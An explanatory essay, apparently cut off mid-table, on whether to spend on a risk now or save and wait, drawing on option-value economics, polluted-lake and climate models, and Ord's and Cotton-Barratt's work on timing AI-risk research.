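# Acting early on a risk or waiting: insurance, compounding investments and the value of information

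## The choice between acting now and acting later

People prepare for many dangers without knowing when they will come. A new disease may begin to spread next winter or in forty years. A lake that takes in sewage may lose its trout for good this decade, much later, or never. Anyone guarding against such a danger has limited money and working hours, and can use any part of them for protection now or reserve it until the danger is closer and easier to make out. Governments, charities and young scientists choosing a field all have to judge which would do more good.

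*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from over a hundred experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" facing AI policymakers. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its society exposed to serious harm. Economists had encountered much the same problem decades earlier in decisions about forests and polluted lakes.

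### Protecting, building capacity and finding out

"Acting early" covers three very different activities. *Direct work* addresses the danger itself, for example by developing a vaccine or building a sewage plant. *Building capacity* means increasing the resources available later, by investing money, training people or founding organisations. *Finding out* means studying the danger and the possible protections to learn where later effort should go.

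Someone who does direct work on a risk early has to guess what the danger will look like, and may guess wrong. Money, skills and political influence carry less of that risk, because their owner can decide later where to use them. This is one reason the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), favoured building them up early and leaving most direct work for later. Learning more about the danger helps only if the answer arrives while someone still has a choice to make.

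In practice the categories overlap. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, an essay on planning for advanced AI, points out that direct work to prepare for an early arrival also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if AI arrives late. A grant to a vaccine laboratory pays for one candidate vaccine and also trains virologists who may later work on another disease. It still helps to ask which activity somebody has in mind, because "more should happen now" may be true of training without being true of direct work on the same danger.

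### The threat date and expected value

The *threat date* is the date by which protection against a danger has to be ready. People usually know only its probability distribution, meaning how likely each possible date is, and this distribution differs between dangers. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* describes the risk from asteroids as roughly even over time, and climate change as likely to have moderate effects soon and potentially large ones later.

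The distribution of possible arrival dates can be very wide. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave his own distribution for the arrival of AI powerful enough to take over the world if its aims turned out wrong, and able to double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, meaning he thought it about as likely to arrive before then as to arrive later or never, and his 80% interval ran from 3 years to 100 years. Ord uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, to show that a single year is a poor summary of such a belief. The forecast implies a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. The next term is the most likely, but a planner who prepared only for that term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until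 the events are at hand, so he doesn't expect the distribution to narrow in time to be useful.

To compare plans under this kind of uncertainty, we can calculate each plan's *expected value* by multiplying what it would achieve in each possible case by the probability of that case, then adding the results. Ord applies this to writing a book. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at about 1 in 5. If a book that comes too late achieves nothing, writing one has about 80% of the expected value it would have if there were certain to be enough time. Ord had once assumed a larger loss because he thought there was no time left for another book.

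### What early work loses, and what later work adds

Some early work proves useless. A researcher may spend ten years on a protection against the wrong version of a danger, or on a problem that other people would have solved anyway. The *relevance factor* is the share of a piece of early work, from 0 to 1, that is still useful when the danger arrives. If it is 0.3, ten years of work today achieve as much as three years of well-aimed work done just before the threat date. The idea comes from *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015), which presents a model with a term for how relevant an extra unit of present work will be. The factor is generally lower for distant threat dates, because more can change in the meantime. Ord calls the underlying difficulty *nearsightedness*.

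*Diminishing returns* means that each further unit of work on a problem adds less than the one before. The first team to study a disease can pick the most promising approach, while the fiftieth must choose from what the others passed over. This matters for timing because the total work done on a threat depends on when the threat arrives. Cotton-Barratt observes that a danger that comes late will have had many more years of work, done by a richer world, so an extra unit of work makes less difference to it than to a danger that comes soon.

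An *irreversible choice* is one that nobody can undo later at reasonable cost. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that its owner can clear for farming. Clearing the forest now rules out preserving it later, while leaving it standing keeps both options open. The chapter acknowledges that irreversibility is a matter of degree, since a secondary forest may grow back with different ecological features.

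Irreversibility can favour acting early as well as waiting. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) examines cases in which doing nothing is the irreversible choice. Pollution feeds the algae in a lake and reduces its trout. If it goes on too long, another fish may take the trout's place, and the trout do not return even when the water is almost as clean as before. An authority that controls the pollution can allow the discharges again if it learns that the lake was never close to this point, but one that waits and learns the opposite cannot undo the damage. The cost of acting may also be partly irreversible, because a treatment plant has few other uses. The OECD finds both kinds of irreversibility in climate policy, where it may be impossible to recover either the money spent on control or the cooler climate. Which of them matters more depends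 on the case.

### An example in which waiting wins

In an invented example, a danger arrives in year 5 with probability 0.1, in year 30 with probability 0.5, and never with probability 0.4. A funder has a budget of 100 for direct work and can either spend it all now or invest it at 4% a year after inflation and spend it in year 30. By then it would have grown to about 324 (100 × 1.04^30).

Work done now has a relevance factor of 0.8 if the danger comes in year 5 and 0.3 if it comes in year 30. Work done in year 30, when everyone can see what the danger looks like, has a relevance factor of 1. Multiplying the money by the relevance factor gives the effective units of protection, and for now every unit counts equally.

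| Threat date | Probability | Effective units if the funder spends now | Effective units if the funder waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Year 30 | 0.5 | 30 | 324 |
| Never | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected value** | | **23** | **162** |

Spending now yields 0.1 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 23. Waiting yields 0.5 × 324 = 162, about seven times as much. The zero in the top row of the last column reflects the harsh assumption that the danger in year 5 strikes without warning, before the patient funder has spent any of the roughly 122 it has in the bank.

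The inputs are made up, though not absurd. For his model of AI risk, Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford. He counted arrival within twenty years as soon and arrival in the following five decades as later. The median guess was that soon was 0.22 times as likely as later, and the example uses 0.2. Guesses of how relevant present work is to an early arrival, relative to a late one, ran from 0.5 to 3 times. The example uses 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, which is near the top of that range. There were only five of these guesses, and they concerned work tailored to each scenario, whereas the funder here buys one kind of work for both. Ord speaks of "a few percent real return", enough to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. At the example's 4%, money doubles in about eighteen years, which slightly favours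 waiting. At 2.5% the budget would reach only 210 and waiting would yield 105, still well ahead.

### Which assumptions produce the result

If the danger comes in year 30, the patient funder has 324 effective units against 30, nearly eleven times as many. Interest accounts for a factor of 3.24, and the rise in relevance from 0.3 to 1 accounts for a factor of 3.33.

Either interest or better knowledge later is enough on its own to make waiting the better choice. Without interest, waiting yields 50 and spending now still yields 23. With interest and perfect foresight, work done today is fully relevant at both dates, so spending now yields 60, but waiting still yields 162. Spending now is better only when both advantages of waiting disappear. It then yields 60 and waiting yields 50, because early work protects at both dates and late work at only one.

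Two people could disagree sharply about when the danger will arrive and still both conclude that the funder should wait. If the chance that it never comes stays at 0.4, the chance that it arrives in year 5 has to rise from 0.1 to about 0.47 before the two plans are equally good.

Some of the simplifications favour waiting, such as the assumption that a unit of protection costs the same in year 30 as today. The economist Philip Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, argues that for a donor who expects to learn nothing, the decision comes down roughly to whether the interest rate is higher than the rate at which doing good becomes more expensive. If the price of protective work rose 4% a year faster than other prices, 324 in year 30 would buy only what 100 buys now. Waiting would then yield 50, and its whole lead would come from better targeting. The assumption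 that the danger comes without warning, on the other hand, counts against waiting. If the patient funder saw the danger coming in year 5 and managed to spend all 122 on fully relevant work, the expected value of waiting would rise by 12.

A real funder can also spend part of the budget and keep the rest. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a fuller model in which a single funder decides each year how much to spend on reducing the risk from human-level AI. Savings earn interest, further spending brings diminishing returns, and finished research can lose relevance. The model uses a probability distribution for the arrival date. In most of their scenarios, the best plan was to spend between 5% and 35% of the capital a year during the 2020s, with the highest rate where arrival was likely to be early and safety hard to achieve. This was true even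 though they assumed that savings would grow at 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%, far above the 4% in the example. A high return on savings is therefore not enough by itself to justify waiting. Their percentages date from 2022 and depend on guesses that they urge readers to replace with their own, but the comparison shows how much the result of a simple sum like 23 against 162 depends on the factors it leaves out.

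Each of the main reasons for acting early changes a different assumption in that sum. The insurance argument drops the assumption that every effective unit is equally valuable, because 80 units may be worth far more to people who would otherwise face the danger with none than to people who already have hundreds. Some work cannot be hurried, and in those cases the 324 available in year 30 will not produce protection by the end of that year, whatever the funder is willing to pay. Money spent now on training or recruiting people may return more than 4% a year, which would make it a better investment than leaving the budget in the bank. Governments may make irreversible decisions long before the danger arrives, and the table omits the value of knowledge that reaches them before they decide. The relevance factor also may not rise from 0.3 to 1 with time alone, because somebody may have to do the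 research that raises it.

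## Why waiting has value

About half of the patient funder's lead in the invented example came from knowing, by year 30, what the danger looked like. A funder who waits won't learn that much about every danger. But Ord and the economist Robin Hanson have both argued that the gain from waiting can be large, and environmental economists can calculate the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

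### Aiming at a distant danger

The Global Priorities Project, a small research group in Oxford, published Ord's essay on the timing of labour in 2014. It opens with the example of someone who considers AI the largest threat to humanity's survival and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then discover that another danger was more pressing, or that she had worked on a minor part of this one. Mainstream AI researchers might have solved her problem without her, or rules on AI research might have achieved more than any technical work. Ord doesn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thinks she left more to luck than she had to, because she could have done the work later with a better idea of what mattered.

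Ord finds it "quite plausible" that specific research on such a risk is worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be later. This is a guess, not a calculation, but several moderate factors can multiply to a number that small. Suppose a researcher has a 0.5 chance of picking the right danger, a 0.5 chance of picking the right approach to it, and a 0.6 chance of doing work that nobody else would have done anyway. Suppose also that today's tools make her 0.6 times as productive as later ones would. The product of these four numbers is 0.09. If all four were 0.8, it would be 0.41, so the guess depends on several judgments that could easily be somewhat too pessimistic.

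Ord concludes that in the decade after 2014, people who wanted to reduce risks to humanity's survival should put more of their effort into growth, improving their own skills and organisations, and course setting, which is work that decides where later effort will go. In later decades, more of the effort should go to research on specific risks. Career advice would shift from building a movement or setting its course, to accumulating flexible resources such as money and influence, and then to specialist technical work. Ord thinks an hour of early growth or course setting could plausibly produce ten times as much value as an hour of early research on specific risks. He makes an exception for research that must be done in many sequential stages, though he is less certain of this factor than of the others.

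Ord also accepts that some direct research has to come early. It may show whether a risk is credible, make the subject respectable enough for academics to join, or give donors and recruits something concrete to support. In each case he values the early research for its effect on what people do afterwards. One reader on the EA Forum, where Ord also posted the essay, thought this undersold the research itself. The reader argued that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while those who only talk about research attract talkers. The reader also argued that trying things teaches lessons that theorising doesn't, and that a movement may disband or its members lose interest before the postponed work begins. That last point seems to me the most serious problem for a plan to wait, because the plan depends on people still caring in twenty years.

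The essay relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. That left at least 25 years, which Ord called a long time. His own median for transformative AI, a related but different event, is now 2038, about twelve years away. The decade he set aside for preparatory work ended in 2024. Nearsightedness is still a reason to delay work on a danger thirty years away, but it is a weaker reason to delay work on AI risk than it was in 2014, because less time remains to learn more about it.

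Knowing that something will matter enormously may not be enough to act on. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go well in a way that would still show today. He doubted that this person could have done much, even knowing how important industry would become. Garfinkel wanted evidence that events could go either way and that the result would last. He was still fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance, partly because so few people were doing it.

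### Learning from systems that exist

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson starts with how other broad technologies, such as energy and transport, developed. Many suppliers competed, abilities rose gradually, and people mostly dealt with problems as they appeared. If AI develops the same way, a taxi firm whose scheduling system stops sending cars to passengers will quickly notice and replace it. Hanson compares larger failures to coups, in which the managers of a firm or an army stop answering to its owners or government. He thinks existing methods usually cope with those, and that liability insurance can cover much of the harm to bystanders.

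He therefore sees little point in planning how to control AI systems long before anyone has seen in detail how they do tasks where losing control would matter. He writes that such detail "has usually been the key to controlling past systems". He adds that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. At the earlier example's 4% return, and with analysts' wages rising 2% a year faster than prices, one salary saved today would pay for about 1.8 analysts in thirty years. This gain depends on someone keeping the money invested, so a government that cancels a research programme and spends the savings on roads will have no fund to pay analysts later.

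The main exception, which Hanson names himself, is a sudden jump in which a few key insights carry one system far beyond all others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on AI risk, expected such a jump. Hanson calls this kind of progress "lumpy" and considers it unlikely, because jumps in narrow fields tend to average out across a broad one. He does not mind small groups studying unlikely scenarios on small budgets, but he objects to treating a sudden jump as the normal case. He is also puzzled by people who reject the sudden-jump view but still want early work on control.

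The value of waiting depends largely on whether small failures come before large ones. The taxi firm can learn from its mistake because the mistake is visible and cheap to repair. A patient funder who sees a danger coming can still spend the savings on it, but if the danger jumps suddenly, the funder spends nothing in time. Hanson's history supports waiting when minor accidents give warning of a danger. It supports waiting much less when the first serious accident is also the one that people most needed to prevent.

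### When research gets cheaper

One reason Ord gives for his guess of a tenth is that researchers might do the same work more easily with tools that other people build later. This would favour waiting even if today's researcher knew exactly what to work on. If better tools cut the cost of a unit of protection by 3% a year, the patient funder could buy about 808 units in year 30 instead of 324, and the expected value of waiting would rise from 162 to 404.

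AI systems that can do research themselves would be an extreme case of such a tool. If they can soon do in an afternoon what now takes a skilled person a year, that person might as well spend the year on something else. But the help may arrive too late, especially against dangers from AI, because the systems able to do the safety research may appear at about the same time as the systems that make it urgent. The help may also be of little use unless people have already done some groundwork, such as deciding which questions matter and building tests that separate sound results from those that only look sound.

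An invented calculation can include both replies. Ten researchers have ten years, after which AI may give them half a year of powerful help before the danger arrives. If they spend the ten years on direct research with a relevance factor of 0.3, they produce the equivalent of 30 years of well-aimed work. If they spend them on groundwork, they produce nothing directly, but AI help then makes each of them 20 times as productive instead of 5 times. The half-year is worth 100 years of work with the groundwork (10 × 0.5 × 20) and 25 without it.

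Suppose the chance that the help arrives in time is 0.5. Groundwork then yields an expected 50, direct research yields 42.5 (30 + 0.5 × 25), and doing nothing until the help arrives yields 12.5. If the chance is below 0.4, direct research is best. So the prospect of automated research can be a good reason to postpone research that AI could do later, but it also makes preparing for automated research more urgent.

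### What an open choice is worth

Nearsightedness is a reason to wait because early work may turn out to be wasted. Irreversibility is another, because acting too soon can prevent people from using what they learn later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, developed this point in 1974. They considered land that someone might develop before anyone knew what it would be worth undeveloped, and found that an analyst who ignores the prospect of learning undervalues preservation. *Quasi-option value* is the extra value of keeping a choice open that comes from what people will learn before they must make it.

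Suppose developing a piece of land yields 6 now and 12 in a second period. Preserving it yields nothing now. In the second period, preserved land yields 30 if, say, a plant growing there turns out to have a medical use, and nothing if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely. Development is irreversible, but an owner who preserves the land now can still develop it in the second period and collect the 12.

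| What the owner can do | Develop now | Preserve now |
|---|---|---|
| Choose now, once and for all | 18 | 15 |
| Choose again later, without having learned anything | 18 | 15 |
| Choose again later, knowing what the land is worth | 18 | 21 |

If the owner will learn nothing between the periods, preserving the land is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15, and developing it is the better choice. If the owner will learn the truth, they can keep the land if preserving it is worth 30 and develop it for 12 if preserving it is worth nothing. Preserving the land in the first period is then worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 12 = 21, which makes it the better choice.

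Economists measure the advantage in two ways, which Traeger (2013) distinguishes in *What's the Option?*. The quasi-option value is the value of preserving with learning minus its value without learning, here 21 − 15 = 6. The *Dixit–Pindyck option value*, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck took from the theory of financial options, is the value of the best plan when the owner can wait and learn minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never, here 21 − 18 = 3. Learning adds 6 to the value of preserving, but without learning, preserving is worth 3 less than the other plan, so the net gain is 3.

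The two are easy to confuse. Fisher (1997), who had helped to invent one of them, argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that they were equivalent. The first-period returns cancel out in his derivation, but not in the land example, where developing brings in 6 in the first period and preserving brings in nothing. Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with pointing out the difference in 2005. The OECD manual uses "quasi-option value" for the net gain over the best plan without waiting, which is 3 in the land example. Anyone comparing published estimates has to check which quantity each one measures.

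A positive quasi-option value doesn't by itself mean that the owner should wait. Traeger gives the full rule. Let NPV, the net present value, be the advantage of developing now over never developing, and let QOV be the quasi-option value. A third quantity, the simple option value or SOV, is what the owner gains from being able to develop later even if nothing new comes to light. The owner should develop now only if

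NPV > QOV + SOV.

In the example, NPV is 18 − 15 = 3, QOV is 6 and SOV is 0. The owner waits because QOV and SOV together exceed NPV. If developing yielded 10 in the first period instead of 6, NPV would be 7 and QOV would still be 6. NPV would then exceed the sum of QOV and SOV, so the owner should develop at once and the Dixit–Pindyck value would be zero.

SOV matters when developing later is worth more than preserving for ever. Suppose the chance that the land is worth 30 falls to 0.3. Without learning, preserving it for ever is then worth 9 and developing it in the second period is worth 12, so SOV is 3. With learning, preserving now is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 12 = 17.4, so QOV is 17.4 − 12 = 5.4. SOV and QOV add up to 8.4, slightly less than the NPV of 9, so the owner does better to develop now. Comparing the 18 from developing now with the 17.4 from preserving gives the same answer.

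What the owner learns must also be able to change the decision. If preservation would yield either 14 or 16, its expected value would still be 15, but finding out which would be worth nothing because the owner would keep the land in either case. Even information that could change the decision may be too unreliable to justify waiting. If the owner gets a report that is right 80% of the time, the land is worth an expected 24 undeveloped after a good report, and after a bad one the owner develops it for 12. The average is 18, the same as developing now. With a report that is right 70% of the time, the average is 16.5, so waiting is worse than developing now. People who call for delay until "more is known" are often relying on the information being fairly accurate and coming in time.

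There are few real-world estimates of the value of waiting. The OECD manual describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified preserving more of it. This effect was much smaller than that of more ordinary assumptions, such as those about how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how fast its value would rise as forests became scarcer.

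### When doing nothing is the irreversible choice

The numbers from the land example also fit the polluted lake. Suppose that letting factories discharge into the lake saves them 6 now and 12 later but wipes out the trout for good. Controlling the discharge saves nothing now, and later the trout are equally likely to be worth 30 or nothing to the people who live there. Without learning, allowing the discharge is worth 18 and controlling it is worth 15 on average. With learning, the authority can allow the discharge later if the trout prove worthless, which raises the average value of control to 21. Here the authority keeps its options open by acting early.

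Fisher and Hanemann worked out when learning is certain to favour action in this way. They call a period *critical* if an authority that fails to control pollution during it will never afterwards expect control to be worth the cost, whatever it learns. Information that arrives after an uncontrolled critical period is worthless to the authority because it can no longer improve any decision. The same information may still be valuable if the authority did impose controls, so the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for control in that period. Irreversibility here is an economic matter. The period need not be critical if the trout die out but are unimportant compared with the authority's other aims, and it may be critical even if restocking is possible, provided restocking could never be worth its price.

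This is no longer certain if the damage becomes irreversible only after a delay, because the authority can then leave the pollution uncontrolled for one more period, learn something, and still act in time. Fisher and Hanemann could not say in general whether learning would favour control in the first decision. They expected that it would in most cases, but thought that only studies of particular ecosystems could settle the question. They also assumed that information arrives regardless of what the authority does. The case for acting is stronger if people can find out what controls achieve only by imposing them, and weaker if the main uncertainty is about what happens to an uncontrolled lake.

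The irreversible cost of protection is a reason to wait. Suppose a treatment plant costs 10 and would prevent damage of 30, but the damage has only a 50% chance of occurring. Building the plant now is worth 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5. If the authority can wait until it knows whether the damage would occur, and the plant will still prevent all of it, waiting is worth 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10. Waiting is worth more because the authority avoids spending 10 on a plant it doesn't need.

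Now let waiting also do some harm that the plant can't repair afterwards. Write *p* for the probability that the danger is real, *K* for the cost of protection and *L* for the damage that becomes unavoidable during the wait. Leaving interest aside, and provided that protection would still be worth buying after the wait, acting now is better when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *K*.

The left side is the expected damage that waiting makes unavoidable, and the right side is the expected amount wasted on protection that proves unnecessary. In the example, the two sides are equal when *L* is 10. The authority should build if waiting makes more than a third of the damage unavoidable, and wait if it makes less than that unavoidable. Acting now can be right even when the probability is low. At *p* = 0.1, it is right if waiting would lock in damage more than nine times the cost of protection.

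Surveys about real waters suggest that the chance to learn more can make people reluctant to commit to an improvement now, or willing to pay extra for a cautious one. In a survey about Clear Lake in Iowa, described in the OECD manual, Corrigan and colleagues estimated the compensation respondents would need to commit to cleaner water now rather than a year later, when they could know more about its value to them. This was more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement, though the sample had only 158 people. By contrast, Strazzera and colleagues found that respondents asked about a Sardinian wetland would pay extra for cautious improvements that avoided irreversible effects if they had heard that more learning was possible.

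### The two irreversibilities in climate policy

Climate policy combines both problems on a very large scale. Economists have asked whether a society that expects to learn more about the damage should cut emissions more or less today than one that expects to learn nothing. This comparison isolates the effect of expecting to learn, so large cuts may be right in both societies.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, described how irreversible emissions and irreversible investment give opposing reasons for acting early or waiting. A society that will learn more may want to emit less now, because it can't take the gases back if the damage proves serious. It may also want to invest less in pollution control, because the equipment goes to waste if the damage proves small. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion with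 a model that includes both kinds of irreversibility. Irreversible warming adds an option value to early action if there is some chance that society will later wish it could undo past emissions, while irreversible investment in cutting emissions weighs against early action.

Even without any sunk equipment, the prospect of learning more can support higher emissions now. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a society that consumes a possibly toxic good in two periods. Part of what it consumes in the first period remains harmful in the second, when scientists will know more about how harmful the good is. Better science lets the society consume more in the second period on average, because it can consume freely if the findings are reassuring. People who expect to be better off later have less reason to hold back now. But better science also makes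 later consumption depend more on the findings, and people who dislike that added variability will want to hold back now as a precaution.

Which motive is stronger depends on the shape of the utility function *v*, which describes how much people value each level of consumption. The strength of the wealth motive depends on *absolute risk aversion*, A = −*v*″/*v*′, and that of the precautionary motive on *absolute prudence*, P = −*v*‴/*v*″, where *v*′, *v*″ and *v*‴ are the first three derivatives of *v*. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of better science justifies consuming less now only if P is larger than 2A. This condition is sufficient only for certain families of utility functions, or for risks that are small or have just two possible outcomes.

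For the common type of utility function with constant relative risk aversion γ, A = γ/*x* and P = (γ + 1)/*x* at consumption *x*, so P is larger than 2A exactly when γ is below 1. At γ = 1 the function is logarithmic, so a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. The two motives then cancel, and expected learning doesn't change what the society should do today, unless it might later want negative emissions and be unable to have them. In that case, learning favours restraint.

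Gollier and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which scientific news could at most shift the odds of serious harm from 50–50 to 70–30 in either direction. With γ = 0.5, the best first-period consumption fell from 10 when the news was useless to 4 when it was most informative, and to less than 2 when the society also couldn't reverse what it had released. With γ = 2, better news raised consumption if releases could be reversed, and had no consistent effect if they couldn't. Economists' estimates of γ ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the theory is consistent with a wide range of policies. Gollier and colleagues suggested that climate models that assume logarithmic utility and no limit on reversing emissions might show little effect of learning partly because of those assumptions.

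In 1980 Larry Epstein gave sufficient conditions for the prospect of learning to favour the more flexible choice, and other conditions for it to favour the less flexible one. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming met neither set, so economists could not use his theorem to determine whether the prospect of learning favours larger or smaller emissions cuts now. They found a separate condition under which it does favour larger cuts. In the working-paper version, they also added learning to an existing numerical model of warming. For most of the values they tried, a society that expected better information should cut emissions less now than one that didn't.

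*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) later concluded that learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had generally recognised, and that Epstein's theorem applies more widely than earlier work had indicated. It also found that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy* (Lange and Treich, 2008) judged that neither uncertainty nor the prospect of learning is a general argument for higher or lower emissions today, and that analysts have to examine the particular costs and benefits over time.

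## Insurance against a danger that arrives sooner than expected

In the invented example, waiting beat spending now by 162 effective units to 23. The patient funder had nothing ready if the danger came in year 5, but this made a difference of only 8 units (0.1 × 80) because the comparison counted every unit equally. Having nothing ready would matter more with diminishing returns, because the first units would then be the most valuable.

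Cotton-Barratt built his 2015 models around the point that fewer people can prepare for a danger that arrives sooner. Only people working today can prepare for one that comes in five years, whereas many others, including some who are now children, will have a chance to work on one that comes in fifty. Each unit of work today therefore makes more difference to the earlier danger. He also gives a simpler reason to prefer early dates, since some other disaster may ruin long-term preparations before anyone can use them.

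People often call such work insurance, in the broad sense of spending now on protection that helps only in an unlikely but damaging case. Advocates of research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight use the word this way. However, the reasoning differs from that behind a household insurance policy.

### Insurance without risk aversion

Suppose someone owns 200,000, of which 150,000 is a house with a 1% chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is 1,500. If the owner has logarithmic utility, so that losing 1% of their wealth hurts equally whether they are rich or poor, they would pay up to about 2,750 for full cover. They accept a lower average wealth to avoid a small chance of losing most of it. An owner who cared only about average wealth would pay at most 1,500, and would normally go uninsured because insurers charge more than the expected loss to cover their own costs.

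Early work on a danger can be worthwhile even for someone who has no aversion to risk and only compares expected values. The possibility of an early arrival gets more weight than its probability suggests, because little other work would have been done by then and so early work would make more difference. Unlike household insurance, which lowers the buyer's average wealth, early work of this kind raises the average chance of success. Someone who also dislikes risk may have a further reason to do it.

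### How much an extra unit of work adds

To put a number on the difference, we need to know how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt has an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, such as how to build an economical fusion reactor. He assumes that *D* units of work solve a problem and anything less achieves nothing. Nobody knows *D* even roughly, which he defines as no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 units, having more than a 30% chance of containing *D*.

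Suppose *D* could lie anywhere from 10 to 100,000 units, with a 25% chance for each of the four tenfold ranges and an even spread on a logarithmic scale. If *x* and *y* are the ends of the whole range, the chance that *z* units of work are enough is

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

With 50 units of work, the chance of success is 17.5%, and adding 80 more raises it to 27.8%. With 2,000 units the chance is 57.5%, and the same 80 units raise it only to 58.0%. These returns are *logarithmic*, so every doubling of the total adds the same amount, here about 7.5 percentage points. The chance of success from one extra unit is 1/(*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)), which is inversely proportional to the work already done, *z*.

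For a danger with a deadline, *z* is the total work done by the threat date. An extra unit of work today rarely solves the problem immediately, but it lets everyone who comes later start one unit further on. It therefore makes the difference only if the total would otherwise have fallen just short of the solution.

### Two models and their estimates

Cotton-Barratt applied this to AI, comparing early arrival (within twenty years of 2015) with late arrival (in the following fifty). He left out the possibility that human-level AI would come later still or never. In his direct-value model, an extra unit of work aimed at one of these scenarios has a value proportional to

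*p* × *n* / *r*,

where *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is the relevance factor of the work and *r* is the total relevant work that people will have done by the deadline. Dividing the value for early arrival by the value for late arrival gives the ratio between them.

The model assumes that the extra unit of work doesn't change how much anyone else does. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he also built a growth model, which assumes that work attracts more work. Total effort on each problem grows exponentially, and raising the total so far by 1% also raises it by 1% at every later date. With logarithmic returns, 1% more work adds the same chance of success whether the total is 50 units or 2,000, so the deadline no longer matters. A unit of work is then worth *p*/*h*, where *h* is all the work done so far.

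His colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates.

| Quantity | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival relative to late | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early relative to late | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by the deadline, late relative to early | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done so far, late relative to early | 5 | 3 | 1–10 |

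In the direct-value model, work aimed at early arrival was about 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), even though early arrival was much less likely. In the growth model, the ratio was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He noted that the growth model probably favours late arrival too much, because it assumes that growth does not level off before the deadline.

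The estimates were few and all came from one institute, and only the probability estimates were made after a discussion. The direct-value ratio is 0.12 using the lowest figure in every row and 153 using the highest. These extremes may combine different people's views and so exaggerate the disagreement, but Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one colleague's estimates for another's could reverse the answer. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, though he thought the results weakly favoured doing more for early arrival.

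Uncertainty about *r* adds to the case for early work, because the formula uses the average of 1/*r*. Suppose others will contribute either 10 or 90 units before an early deadline, with equal probability. The average contribution is 50, but the average of 1/*r* is 1/18, so an extra unit is worth as much as if others were certain to contribute 18.

Cotton-Barratt had another reason to suspect that people neglect early arrival. Suppose the chance of it really is 1%. In most of the other 99% of cases, people will look back with better understanding and conclude that the chance was always close to zero. It is hard to ask somebody to spend twenty years on work that will probably look foolish afterwards. A reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, his online announcement of the models, asked what such work might be. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the most plausible designs for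 advanced AI, finding ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case AI could learn values easily. He added that all of these might turn out to be useless.

### The invented example with other people's work

The funder's choice changes a great deal once the calculation includes other people's contributions and logarithmic returns. Suppose others will have contributed 50 effective units if the danger comes in year 5 and 2,000 if it comes in year 30. The funder's gain in each case is now the logarithm of the new total divided by the old one. Spending everything now raises the year-5 total from 50 to 130, for a gain of ln(130/50) = 0.956. The score is the sum of the two gains, each multiplied by its probability, which is 0.1 for year 5 and 0.5 for year 30.

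| Plan | Gain if the danger comes in year 5 | Gain if it comes in year 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend all 100 now | 0.956 | 0.015 | 0.103 |
| Spend 80 now and keep 20 | 0.824 | 0.043 | 0.104 |
| Keep everything | 0 | 0.150 | 0.075 |

If the difficulty ranges from 10 to 100,000 units as before, dividing a score by 9.21 converts it to a probability. Spending everything now raises the chance of getting through safely by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 0.8 for keeping everything.

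Spending about 80 now is best, but it is only slightly better than spending the whole budget. Spending 60 now also scores about 0.103. A funder choosing between 60 and 100 therefore loses little either way, but saving everything gives up more than a quarter of the achievable score.

Fairly small changes to the assumptions make waiting better again. The next table varies one assumption at a time and compares keeping everything with spending everything now. When the probability that the danger arrives in year 5 changes, the probability that it never arrives stays at 0.4.

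| Assumption | Value in the example | Waiting is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
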